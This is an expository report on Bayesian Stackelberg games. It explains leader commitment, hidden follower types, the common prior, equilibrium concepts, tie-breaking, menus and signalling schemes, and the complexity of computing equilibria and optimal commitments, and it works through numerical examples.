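# Bayesian Stackelberg Games: Hidden Types, Equilibrium and Repeated Leader-Follower Play

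## Leaders, followers and private types

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and another, the follower, sees it before choosing his own action. Economists first used the model for a market in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. Researchers have since applied it to security, where guards commit to a patrol pattern and an attacker watches before he picks a target. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader does not know the follower's preferences, or "type". She knows only which types are possible and how probable each one is, much as a shopkeeper knows that some customers would pay a high price but cannot tell which ones. The theory concerns what the leader should commit to, how to calculate it, and what changes when the game is repeated, so that she can learn from the follower's choices and he can try to keep her from learning.

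### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Game theorists write a small game as a table. One player picks a row and the other a column, and the cell where the row and column meet lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player wants an outcome, and they need not be money.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

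A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them, such as row 1 with probability 0.3 and row 2 with probability 0.7. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Against the 0.3–0.7 mix, the column player expects 0.3 from left and 0.7 from right, so right is his best response. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) gives the usual extension to mixed strategies, in which a mixed strategy is a best response if every action it uses is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

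Suppose the two players choose at the same time. Row 1 gives the row player one unit more than row 2 in either column, so she plays it whatever she expects him to do. He can work this out, so he plays left, which gives him 1 rather than 0. Row 1 and left is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives her 2.

### Stackelberg's firms

The idea of letting one player go first comes from the study of duopoly, a market with two sellers. In Augustin Cournot's older model, both firms choose their output at the same time. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg asked what happens if one firm sets its output first and the other sees it before choosing its own. His book was not published in English until 2010, as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*.

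In the simplest version, the price starts at $a$ and falls one for one with total output, and each unit costs $c$ to make. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, solve it backwards, starting with the follower's choice. If the leader produces $q$, the follower earns most by producing $(a-c-q)/2$. The leader takes this into account and produces $(a-c)/2$, so the follower produces $(a-c)/4$. If $a-c=12$, the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes 3, the price is 3 above $c$, and their profits are 18 and 9. If they had chosen at the same time, each would have made 4 units and earned 16.

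The leader's 6 units are not a best response to the follower's 3, because she would earn more, 20.25, by making 4.5. But he limits himself to 3 only because she cannot reduce her output. If she could, he would expect her to do so and would produce more himself, and they would end up making 4 units each.

Stackelberg did not think the arrangement would last. The follower earns less than the leader, so neither firm will accept following, and one that gives in will later try again for the lead, according to Wako and Ohta's account of his view. When both firms make the leader's 6 units, the price drops to cost and neither makes a profit. Later economists looked for ways to fix the roles, such as an investment that a firm cannot undo, like a large plant. Most work on hidden types takes the roles as given.

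The economist Eric Maskin, recommending the translation, wrote that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium, which game theorists developed many years later. It requires each player's plan to be optimal from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This rules out the follower's threat to flood the market unless the leader cuts back, because once she has fixed her output, carrying out the threat would lose him money too.

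### What commitment is worth

Any game in a table can be played with a leader. If the row player above commits to row 2 and the column player sees this, his best response is to play right, and she gets 3 instead of 2.

She does better still by mixing. Let $p$ be the probability that she plays row 1. His expected payoff is $p$ from left and $1-p$ from right, so he goes right when $p$ is below one half. Her payoff is then $4p+3(1-p)=3+p$, which rises towards 3.5 as $p$ approaches one half. Above one half he switches to left and her payoff falls to $1+p$, which is at most 2. Her best commitment is to play each row with probability one half, which gives her 3.5.

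At exactly one half he is indifferent, and she gets 3.5 only if he chooses right. Most authors assume that he does. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) gives the standard definition of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which is an optimal commitment together with a best response where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), it is the most widely used solution concept for these games. The assumption matters little in this example, because with 0.49 on row 1 he strictly prefers right and she still gets 3.49. Conitzer (2016) makes the same point in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, using the same game with each of the leader's payoffs one unit lower.

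Promising to play row 2 helps her, even though row 2 is worse for her in both columns, because the promise changes which column he chooses. Moving from row 1 to row 2 lowers her payoff by one unit in either column, but his move from left to right raises it by two, so she gains one unit overall. With the half-half mix she loses only half a unit on average and still gains the two. Under either commitment, she would switch to row 1 if she could, because it gives her 4 when he plays right, but he plays right only because she can't switch.

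An announcement alone would therefore achieve nothing. As Conitzer notes, the column player would see that the row player gains one unit by breaking her word whatever he does, so he would still play left. The commitment has to bind her, and he has to see it before he moves.

A mixed commitment also requires that the follower see the probabilities without seeing the draw. If the leader tossed the coin first and showed him the row, he would answer row 1 with left and row 2 with right, and she would average 2.5, less than she gets from committing to row 2 outright. Committing to a mixture therefore differs from randomising over commitments. The mixture makes sense in the situation Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe, where followers can observe the leader's long-run distribution over actions but not what she does on the day. A burglar who has watched a guard's rounds for months is roughly in that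 position.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy always does at least as well as in her best Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to her own part of that equilibrium and the follower's part remains a best response. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a broader result. They compared the whole range of payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium with those from Nash equilibria and from correlated equilibria, in which the players act on related signals, and found that leadership is at least as good for her as either.

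Committing to a pure strategy carries no such guarantee. In matching pennies, the leader wins if two coins match and the follower wins if they differ. A leader who commits to heads loses every time, while one who commits to a fair toss breaks even. Conitzer observes that in all zero-sum games like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best mixed commitment is the strategy with the best worst case. The leader would also play that strategy in a Nash equilibrium, so she gains nothing by leading. The follower can be worse off when the leader commits. In the earlier game, he gets 1 in simultaneous play but only 0.5 against the half-half mix.

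### Harsanyi's lottery

So far the leader has known the follower's payoff, the second number in every cell. Often she would not, and until the 1960s game theory had little to offer her. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi attributed this to an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose two rival sellers set prices without knowing each other's costs. The first seller's price depends on what she believes about the second's costs, on what she thinks he believes about hers, on what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on without end.

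He solved this by adding a move at the start, in which chance, which game theorists call "nature", draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees only his or her own type. For example, suppose each of two sellers has either low or high costs, with probability 0.4 that both are low, 0.4 that both are high, and 0.1 for each of the two mixed cases. A seller with low costs divides 0.4 by 0.5 and concludes that her rival's costs are low with probability 0.8. She can also work out what he believes about her. With probability 0.8 he has low costs and believes hers are low with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 he has high costs and believes hers are low with probability 0.2. All further beliefs about beliefs can be calculated from the same four probabilities.

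Harsanyi described the gain as a change from incomplete to imperfect information. A player has incomplete information if he does not know the rules of the game, including the payoffs. He has imperfect information if he knows the rules but has not seen some earlier move, as in a card game where he cannot see the other hands. With the lottery added, every player knows the rules, including the odds, but sees only part of what nature drew. Game theorists already had methods for games of imperfect information. The Nash equilibria of the enlarged game, which specify an action for every type, serve as the solutions of the original one.

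A type in Harsanyi's sense is everything a player knows privately, including beliefs about the others. For a follower who only responds to a commitment, the type reduces to the follower's payoffs. Payoffs can also represent which actions are available. If the leader is unsure whether the follower can take some action, she can treat it as open to every type but assign it a payoff so low for some types that they would never choose it.

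The lottery need not be taken literally, and Harsanyi offered more than one reading of it. In one, chance picks the players themselves out of large populations in which the types are mixed. This suits a leader who meets a stream of followers, since the probabilities are then the shares of each type among them. A leader who faces a single follower for years has no such population, and her probabilities express only her own uncertainty. The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed another reading, in which each type is a separate player who decides what to do, and the lottery then selects the players whose decisions count. A follower with ten types and two actions becomes ten followers with two actions each, instead of one player with $2^{10}=1{,}024$ plans to choose from.

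### The common prior

In its basic form, Harsanyi's construction assumes that there is one probability distribution over types and that each player's beliefs come from conditioning it on his or her own type. Economists now call this the common prior assumption. Without it, there would be no single lottery to put at the start of the game. Harsanyi called games that meet this condition consistent, and he showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that the distribution behind a consistent game is essentially unique.

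Beliefs can easily fail the test. For example, the first seller may think her rival is equally likely to have low costs whatever her own costs are, while the second seller's estimate of the chance that her costs are low depends on his own costs. No single set of probabilities for the four cost combinations fits both sellers' beliefs. Selten's version, which has a separate player for each type, can still handle such a case.

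Whether people should be expected to share a prior is disputed. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but in practice refuse to treat probabilities as personal too, even though Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility derives both separately for each person.

In a single round of a Stackelberg game, it makes no difference whether the follower shares the leader's prior. He knows his own payoffs and sees her commitment, so he can find his best response without any belief about her prior. Sharing the prior does matter if they move at the same time, because he then has to guess her strategy. It also matters if they will play again, because he has to judge what she will infer from his current choice. The same is true if she has private information that her commitment might reveal.

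### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $m$, $n$ | number of leader actions and of follower actions |
| $K$ | number of follower types |
| $\mu$ | the prior; $\mu_k$ is the probability of type $k$ |
| $T$ | number of rounds |
| $x$ | the leader's mixed strategy; $x_i$ is the probability of her action $i$ |
| $u^L(i,j)$ | the leader's payoff when she plays $i$ and the follower plays $j$ |
| $u^F_k(i,j)$ | the payoff of a type-$k$ follower in the same case |

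The probabilities $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are never negative and add up to 1. Writing $x$ in place of $i$ means taking the expected payoff, so that

$$u^L(x,j)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i\,u^L(i,j),$$

and likewise for the follower. A best response of type $k$ to $x$ is any action $j$ that makes $u^F_k(x,j)$ as large as possible. It is enough to consider single actions here, since a follower with several equally good ones gains nothing by mixing them. Where the leader's own payoff depends on the follower's type, $u^L$ takes a subscript $k$ as well.

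The game worked through above has $m=n=2$ and $K=1$. If there is also a second type of follower, who gets 1 from left and 0 from right whatever the leader does, the half-half mix still gives the leader 3.5 against the first type but only 1.5 against the second, who goes left. The leader's expected payoff is then $3.5\mu_1+1.5\mu_2$. If she commits to row 1 instead, both types go left and she gets 2 for certain. The mix is better when $\mu_2$ is below three quarters, and row 1 is better when it is above.

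## What counts as an equilibrium when the follower's type is hidden

A game with a hidden type can have several solutions, depending on whether the leader can commit and on what each player sees before acting. These differences appear in a small game from Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* The follower is type 0 or type 1 with equal probability. The leader's payoff depends only on the actions, not on the follower's type.

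| | Leader, left | Leader, right | Type 0, left | Type 0, right | Type 1, left | Type 1, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Row 2** | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the leader plays row 1. Type 0 expects $4+p$ from left and 2 from right, so he goes left whatever she does. Type 1 expects $4+p$ from left and $3+4p$ from right, so he goes left when $p < 1/3$, goes right when $p > 1/3$, and is indifferent when $p = 1/3$. The leader would most like to play row 2 while type 1 goes right, which would give her 7. But if she always plays row 2, he goes left.

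### Bayes-Nash equilibrium

Suppose first that the two players move at the same time. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium consists of a strategy $x$ for the leader and a strategy $y_k$ for each follower type, where $y_k(j)$ is the probability that type $k$ plays action $j$. It has to meet two conditions:

- every action $j$ that type $k$ uses maximises $u^F_k(x,j)$;
- every action $i$ that the leader uses maximises $\sum_k \mu_k \sum_j y_k(j)\,u^L(i,j)$.

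Each follower type plays a best response to the leader's strategy, and the leader plays a best response to the types' average behaviour, weighted by the prior. The follower observes only his own type before he acts. The leader observes nothing, so she does not update the prior. Neither player can commit, so each must still want to follow their strategy when it is time to act.

Let $r$ be the probability that type 1 goes right. Type 0 always goes left, so the leader expects $5-1.5r$ from row 1 and $5+r$ from row 2. If $r$ is above zero, she strictly prefers row 2. But type 1 gets 4 from left and 3 from right against row 2, so he would not go right. So both types go left in every equilibrium.

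The leader then gets 5 from either row, so she is willing to mix them in any proportion, and type 1 has no reason to switch as long as $p\le 1/3$. The game therefore has infinitely many Bayes-Nash equilibria, one for each $p$ from 0 to 1/3. The leader gets 5 in all of them, but both follower types get $4+p$ and so prefer equilibria with a larger $p$.

### Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium

Now let the leader commit to $x$ and let the follower see it. Write $BR_k(x)$ for the set of type $k$'s best responses to $x$. A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment that solves

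$$\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k\,u^L\big(x,j_k(x)\big),$$

where $j_k(x)$ is the action in $BR_k(x)$ that the leader likes best, together with those responses. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, use this definition and let chance draw the type after the leader has committed. As before, the follower sees her probabilities but not the row she draws, and he needs no beliefs about her. She may learn something about his type from his action, but too late to use it in a single round, so here too she relies on the prior alone. Only she is bound.

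In the example, the leader gets 5 for every $p$ below one third, because both types go left. Above one third, type 1 goes right and she gets $7-5p$ from him. She still gets 5 from type 0, so her average payoff is $6-2.5p$.

| Probability of row 1 | Type 1's response | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 5 |
| 0.3 | left | 5 |
| 1/3 | indifferent | 5 if he goes left, 5 1/6 if he goes right |
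| 0.34 | right | 5.15 |
| 0.4 | right | 5 |
| 1 | right | 3.5 |

Her best commitment is $(1/3, 2/3)$, which gives her 5 1/6. Neither pure commitment gives her more than 5.

The leader's strategy $(1/3, 2/3)$ also appears in one of the Bayes-Nash equilibria, and only type 1's action differs. In simultaneous play, type 1 cannot play right, because the leader would then gain by moving all her weight to row 2, and he would get 3 when he could have had 4. Once the leader has committed, she cannot make that change, so type 1 can safely play right. She therefore gains from commitment even though she might have played the same strategy without it. The follower is no worse off, since both types get 4 1/3, as much as in the best of the Bayes-Nash equilibria.

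### What an indifferent follower does

The leader gets 5 1/6 only if type 1 goes right when he is indifferent. He breaks ties in her favour under the strong rule, which is the usual one, and against her under the weak rule. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* calls these rules "optimistic" and "pessimistic".

Under the weak rule, committing to exactly one third gives the leader 5. If she adds a little weight to row 1, type 1 strictly prefers right, and she gets 5.15 with $p=0.34$ and 5.165 with $p=0.334$. Her payoff keeps rising toward 5 1/6 as $p$ approaches one third from above, but it drops back to 5 at one third itself, so she has no best commitment.

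The strong rule removes this difficulty, and Bollini and colleagues point out that it guarantees that an optimal commitment exists. The leader's strategies divide into best-response regions, one for each way of assigning an action to every type. The example has two, $p\le 1/3$, where both types go left, and $p\ge 1/3$, where type 1 goes right. Each region includes its boundary, and the followers' actions are fixed inside it, so the leader's payoff is linear in her probabilities and reaches a maximum there, often on the boundary. Because followers break ties in her favour, she can achieve that maximum, and the largest of these finitely many maxima is her optimum.

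There is also a reason to expect this behavior from the follower if we treat the commitment as the first move of a larger game, because type 1 then goes right at the tie in every subgame perfect equilibrium. If he went right with probability less than one, the leader would do better the closer she came to one third from above, but worse at one third itself. She would have no best commitment, so the game would have no equilibrium. He needs no goodwill towards her to go right, because he is indifferent at the tie.

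This argument is weaker when the leader cannot remove a tie. Suppose type 0 got the same payoff from right as from left, 5 in row 1 and 4 in row 2. Under the strong rule the leader would commit to row 2. Type 0 would go right and give her 7, type 1 would go left and give her 5, and she would average 6. Under the weak rule she could only approach 5 1/6, as before, since no change in her probabilities would make type 0 strictly prefer right. The strong rule gives her five sixths of a unit more here, so the assumption about ties needs defending.

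### When commitment helps, and by how much

Since the tie-breaking rule can matter, a comparison between commitment and simultaneous play has to compare ranges of payoffs. In their working paper *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs under commitment form an interval. The interval runs from 5 1/6 to 6 in the game with the permanent tie, and it is a single number in generic games, which have no such coincidences among the payoffs. The leader's lowest payoff under commitment is at least as high as her lowest in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the same is true of her highest.

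At the upper end, the earlier argument for a known follower, in which the leader commits to her own part $x$ of an equilibrium, extends to hidden types. With ties in her favour, each type picks the best action for her from his best responses to $x$, so that

$$\sum_k \mu_k \max_{j\in BR_k(x)} u^L(x,j)\;\ge\;\sum_k \mu_k\sum_j y_k(j)\,u^L(x,j).$$

The right-hand side is her equilibrium payoff. The inequality holds for each type separately, so it also holds for the average, whatever the prior.

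We can also write the game with types as an ordinary payoff table, in which the follower chooses a plan with one action for each type. In the example he has four plans. Each cell gives the expected payoffs over the types, the leader's first.

| | Both left | Type 0 left, type 1 right | Type 0 right, type 1 left | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 6 | 3.5, 3.5 | 2, 4.5 |
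| **Row 2** | 5, 4 | 6, 3.5 | 6, 3 | 7, 2.5 |

A plan is a best response in this table exactly when it assigns a best response to every type with positive probability. The Nash equilibria of the table are therefore the Bayes-Nash equilibria of the original game, and the leader's optimal commitment is the same in both. Von Stengel and Zamir's result for two players then applies in full. They found that most of their conclusions do not hold with three or more players, but having many types does not cause this problem, because one type's action does not affect another type's payoff.

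The leader's gain from commitment can be zero. Her best commitment can beat her best Bayes-Nash equilibrium only if it leaves at least one type indifferent between his action and another. If every type strictly prefers his action, a small change in her probabilities doesn't change any type's response, and because the commitment is optimal, no small change raises her payoff. With the responses fixed, her payoff is linear in her probabilities, so no large change would raise it either. Her commitment is then a best response to the types' actions, and the two together form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. This is why the example has a tie at one third.

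*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives two results for two-player normal-form games without hidden types or degenerate payoffs. If the leader's optimal commitment is a pure strategy, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best response, so an optimal commitment that earns her more than every Nash equilibrium must be mixed. If she instead commits to her strategy from an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, she does strictly worse than with her best commitment, unless that strategy also maximizes her worst-case payoff.

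The leader's gain from commitment has no general limit. In the earlier game with a single type, she got 2 in simultaneous play and 3.5 by committing to play each action with probability one half. If her payoffs in the right column were 101 and 100 instead of 4 and 3, she would still get 2 in simultaneous play, but the same commitment would give her 100.5. In the current example, she gains only one sixth.

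These results assume that the leader can commit to any strategy. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader who can commit only to staying within certain sets of actions, such as a range of outputs. If the sets are intervals that divide up her options without overlapping, her payoff lies between what she gets in simultaneous play and what she gets with full commitment. With other collections of sets, she can get less than her worst payoff from simultaneous play, so limited commitment can be worse than none.

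### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

In a single round, the leader learns something about the follower's type from his action only after she has moved. If they play again and she has not committed to a strategy for the next round, she will use what she has learned, and he will anticipate this. Subgame perfection does not determine what she should do, because she cannot observe his type and so does not know which point of the game she has reached. She needs probabilities for his possible types to judge whether a plan is optimal.

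A perfect Bayesian equilibrium supplies them. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for every situation in which a player has to choose without knowing the other's type. Let $h$ be the history of play so far, $b(k\mid h)$ the leader's probability for type $k$ after that history, and $\sigma_k(j\mid h)$ the probability that type $k$ now plays $j$. There are two conditions. After every history, each player's strategy for the rest of the game must maximise his or her expected payoff given the beliefs held there. And once the leader has seen the follower play $j$, her new belief must follow from Bayes' rule whenever it applies:

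$$b(k\mid h,j)=\frac{b(k\mid h)\,\sigma_k(j\mid h)}{\sum_{l} b(l\mid h)\,\sigma_l(j\mid h)}.$$

In the example, suppose that in the first of two rounds type 0 always goes left, while type 1 goes right half the time. A leader who sees right knows that she faces type 1. A leader who sees left divides 0.25, the probability that the follower is type 1 and goes left, by 0.75, the total probability of left, and concludes that she faces type 1 with probability one third. If type 1 always went right, either action would reveal the type.

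If neither type is expected to go right but the follower does, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the basic definition lets the leader believe anything about the follower's type. She might conclude that the follower is type 0, even though going right lowers type 0's payoff by at least 2 in that round. Such beliefs can support implausible equilibria, because a follower may avoid an action only because of what the leader would infer from it. Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions that exclude some of these equilibria.

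In this equilibrium, no player is bound beyond the current round. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy within each round, but her strategy in the next round must be optimal given her beliefs at that point. A leader who can commit in advance to a rule for both rounds does not face that constraint, and in the example she can earn 5 3/8 a round. The follower has beliefs to update only if the leader also has private information.

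### Asking the follower for his type

A leader who can commit may also get information before she plays, by asking for it. Suppose she publishes a menu, which lists one mixed strategy $x^k$ for each type. The follower reports a type, she plays the strategy listed for that report, and he responds to it. He may lie, so the menu has to make honesty worthwhile:

$$\max_j u^F_k(x^k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j u^F_k(x^l,j)\qquad\text{for all types } k \text{ and } l.$$

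The left side is what type $k$ gets by telling the truth, and the right side is what he gets by claiming to be type $l$ and then choosing the action that is best for him.

The idea comes from a 1982 model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a principal deals with an agent who has private information and also takes an action of his own. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends that model and treats Bayesian Stackelberg games as a special case. Myerson showed that the leader loses nothing by considering only menus that make it optimal for the follower to report his type honestly. If a more complicated exchange of messages worked well for her, she could instead ask the follower for his type, work out which messages that type would have sent, and promise to play whatever those messages would have led to. Lying about his type would then be like sending another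 type's messages in the original exchange, which was no better for him.

A menu gives the leader at least as much as the best single commitment, because she can list the same strategy for every type. It gives her at most what she would get if she could see the type, because the honesty condition only narrows her choice. In the running example, these two bounds are equal. She gets 5 against a known type 0 and 5 1/3 from her best commitment against a known type 1, which averages to 5 1/6, the same as she gets from the single commitment. Neither a menu nor knowing the type would help her, because one third is the best choice against type 1 and type 0 goes left anyway.

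Albert and colleagues give another game, in which knowing the type would help the leader but a menu does not. The leader gets 1 if she plays row 1 and the follower goes left, or if she plays row 2 and he goes right, and 0 otherwise. One type always goes left and the other always goes right, so any single commitment earns her one half on average. She wants a menu with row 1 for the left type and row 2 for the right type. But the left type gets 0.5 in row 1 and 1 in row 2, while the right type gets 1 in row 1 and 0.5 in row 2. Each prefers the row meant for the other, so both would lie about their type, and no menu earns her more than one half. If each type's payoffs in the two rows were swapped, both would tell the truth and the menu would earn her 1. A menu therefore beats a single commitment when the leader wants to treat the types differently and each type likes his own treatment at least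 as well as the other's.

The leader can also attach a lottery to each report. Under a randomised menu, after a report of type $k$ she draws the pair of strategy $x^{k,j}$ and recommended action $j$ with probability $\pi_k(j)$. The follower sees the strategy before he acts, and honesty requires

$$\sum_j \pi_k(j)\,u^F_k(x^{k,j},j)\;\ge\;\sum_j \pi_l(j)\,\max_{j'}u^F_k(x^{l,j},j')\qquad\text{for all } k \text{ and } l.$$

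Gan and colleagues proved that one strategy for each pair of report and action is enough. Lotteries can help because the types may value them differently. In the running example, suppose the leader offers either a sure $p=1/3$ or an even chance of $p=0$ or $p=2/3$. Type 0 gets 4 1/3 on average from either. Type 1 gets 4 1/3 from the sure $p=1/3$ but about 4.83 on average from the lottery, because he can go left after one draw and right after the other. A leader can use such a lottery to make a report more attractive to type 1 without making it more attractive to type 0.

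Sometimes the leader has to choose her action before she hears the report, but can still decide what to tell the follower about it. In *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Xu, Freeman and colleagues describe a large firm that wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up works on product 1 with probability 0.55 and on product 2 with probability 0.45. The firm has one research team, which it can put on either product or send on holiday. It gets 1 if the start-up stays out and 0 if it enters. To deter a product-1 start-up, the firm must put the team on product 1 with probability at least two thirds. To deter a product-2 start-up, it must put the team on product 2 with probability at least one half. These probabilities add up to more than one, so the firm cannot deter both types. Its best single commitment deters only the product-1 start-up and earns 0.55.

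The firm does better if it also commits to a rule for giving hints about where the team is, with a different rule for each reported type. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues construct, the team works on product 1 with probability 6/11 and on product 2 with probability 4/11, and is on holiday the rest of the time. With these hints, a product-1 start-up stays out 9/11 of the time and a product-2 start-up 8/11 of the time, and neither gains by lying about its type. The firm earns about 0.78. If it could see the type after placing the team, it could earn about 0.86. Xu and colleagues give 17/22 (about 0.77) and 0.875 for these two payoffs, but those are the values for equally likely types.

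Hints help the firm only if they differ between types. If every type gets the same hint, the start-up has new probabilities for where the team is after seeing it. The firm could have committed to those probabilities directly, so its average payoff over the hints cannot exceed the payoff from its best single commitment.

Whether a leader can use any of this depends on the setting. Albert and colleagues note that in security the two sides often cannot communicate, and that a follower could hardly check a promise to choose at random among mixed strategies. Some leaders can reach each type without asking followers to report their types, which leaves followers no report to falsify. Xu and colleagues give the example of a railway that wants to deter passengers from travelling without tickets. If a passenger's type is his starting station, the railway can post a different notice at each station.

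## Computing Bayes-Nash equilibria and optimal commitments

The games so far were small enough to solve by hand. Larger ones need an algorithm, and how long it takes depends heavily on what the leader wants to find. If she knows the follower's payoffs, she can compute her best commitment quickly, but nobody has a fast general method for finding even one Nash equilibrium. The best commitment also becomes hard to compute when the follower's type is hidden. Since 2006, computer scientists have worked out how hard this problem is and have written programs that can handle games of practical size.

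### From types to plans

The most direct approach is to turn the game into one without types, as in the four-column table of the previous section. If $s=(j_1,\dots,j_K)$ is the plan in which type $k$ plays $j_k$, the payoffs in its column are

$$U^L(i,s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k\,u^L_k(i,j_k),\qquad U^F(i,s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k\,u^F_k(i,j_k).$$

Any method for ordinary games works on the converted game, but the follower has $n^K$ plans, so the table can be enormous. A game with 5 leader actions, 5 follower actions and 10 types takes 500 numbers to describe, two for each cell of ten 5-by-5 tables. The converted table has 9,765,625 columns and almost 98 million numbers.

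Selten's version, with a separate player for each type, avoids this growth. A full table for eleven players would be even larger, but it isn't needed. Type $k$'s payoff depends only on his own action and the leader's, and her payoff is a weighted sum over the types, so the original 500 numbers describe the whole game. The game is therefore a polymatrix game, meaning that every player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games.

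### Searching for equilibria

The support of a strategy is the set of actions that it uses with positive probability. Once the supports are fixed, the conditions for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium become linear. Suppose the leader uses the actions in $S$ and type $k$ uses those in $S_k$. Then there must be numbers $w_k$ and $v$ such that

$$u^F_k(x,j)=w_k \ \text{ for } j\in S_k,\qquad u^F_k(x,j)\le w_k\ \text{ for all other } j,$$

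$$\sum_k\mu_k\sum_j y_k(j)\,u^L_k(i,j)=v\ \text{ for } i\in S,\qquad \text{and}\ \le v\ \text{ for all other } i.$$

The first line involves only the leader's strategy $x$ and the second only the types' strategies $y_k$, so a computer can solve them separately. Support enumeration solves both for every combination of supports.

The running example from the previous section has 27 combinations, but type 0 always goes left, which leaves 9. If the leader uses only row 1, type 1 goes right, so she would rather switch to row 2. If she uses only row 2, both types go left and she has no reason to switch, so this is an equilibrium. If she uses both rows, the search finds the other equilibria from that section, in which both types go left and row 1 has probability at most one third. But with 5 actions for each player and 10 types, there would be $31^{11}$ combinations, or about 25 quadrillion.

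The Lemke-Howson algorithm (1964) finds one equilibrium of a two-player payoff table by following a path. Every action of either player has a label, and a pair of strategies has that label if the action has probability zero or is a best response. An equilibrium has every label. The algorithm starts from an artificial point where neither player plays anything, which also has every label, and drops one of them. It then moves along an edge until it picks up a label. If this is the missing label, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it already has that label, so it drops the old copy by changing the other player's strategy and moves along another edge. A version of the algorithm works directly on polymatrix games, so it does not need the $n^K$ columns. But the path can be exponentially long, and it may end at an equilibrium that is bad for the leader.

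There is good reason to doubt that any method avoids such long searches. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) note in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* that finding one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which can be reached by following a path that may be very long. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (polynomial time). An ordinary game is a Bayesian game with one type, so finding an equilibrium is at least as hard in games with hidden types.

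Finding the equilibrium that is best for the leader, or best by almost any other measure, is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala point out in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that, if the conjecture is true, even an approximately best equilibrium cannot be found in polynomial time.

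### Continuous types

In an auction, a bidder's type is usually the value he places on the item, which can be any number in a range. A plan is then a function from values to bids, and there are too many such functions to list in a table. In simple cases we can still find an equilibrium with algebra. Suppose two bidders have values that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays his own bid. If one of them bids half his value, a bid of $b$ (up to one half) beats him with probability $2b$. The other bidder, with value $v$, therefore has an expected payoff of $2b(v-b)$, which is largest at $b=v/2$. So it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value.

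With $N$ bidders whose values come independently from one distribution $F$ with density $f$, the equilibrium bid $\beta(v)$ satisfies

$$\beta'(v)=(N-1)\,\frac{f(v)}{F(v)}\,\big(v-\beta(v)\big),$$

which a computer can integrate step by step. If the bidders have different distributions, each has his own equation, and the equations depend on one another. They also break down at the lowest value, where $F$ is zero. A common remedy is to guess the highest bid, work down from there, and adjust the guess until the bids at the bottom make sense.

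Auctions of several items at once often have no usable equations for equilibrium bids. One alternative is to round values and bids to a grid, which gives an ordinary Bayesian game with many types. Each type's probability is then shifted repeatedly towards the bids that do best against the others' current strategies. Another is to represent the bidding function by a neural network and adjust it over many simulated auctions. Neither procedure converges in every game, but the result is fairly easy to check by calculating how much each type could gain from its best alternative bid. If no type on the grid can gain more than 0.001, the strategies are an equilibrium of the rounded game to within 0.001.

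### Committing against a known follower

A leader who can commit has an easier problem, provided that she knows the follower's payoffs. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that she can solve it with one linear program for each follower action. A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and computers solve even large ones quickly. The program for action $j$ finds the best commitment that makes $j$ a best response:

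$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i x_i\,u^L(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,u^F(i,j)\ \ge\ \sum_i x_i\,u^F(i,j')\ \text{ for all } j',\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\quad x_i\ge 0.$$

The leader solves all $n$ programs and keeps the commitment with the highest value. In the first game of this report, the program for left requires row 1 to have probability at least one half, and its best value is 2. The program for right requires row 1 to have probability at most one half, and its best value is 3.5, which is the optimum found earlier. A program has no solution if its action is always worse for the follower than another action, because no commitment makes him choose it.

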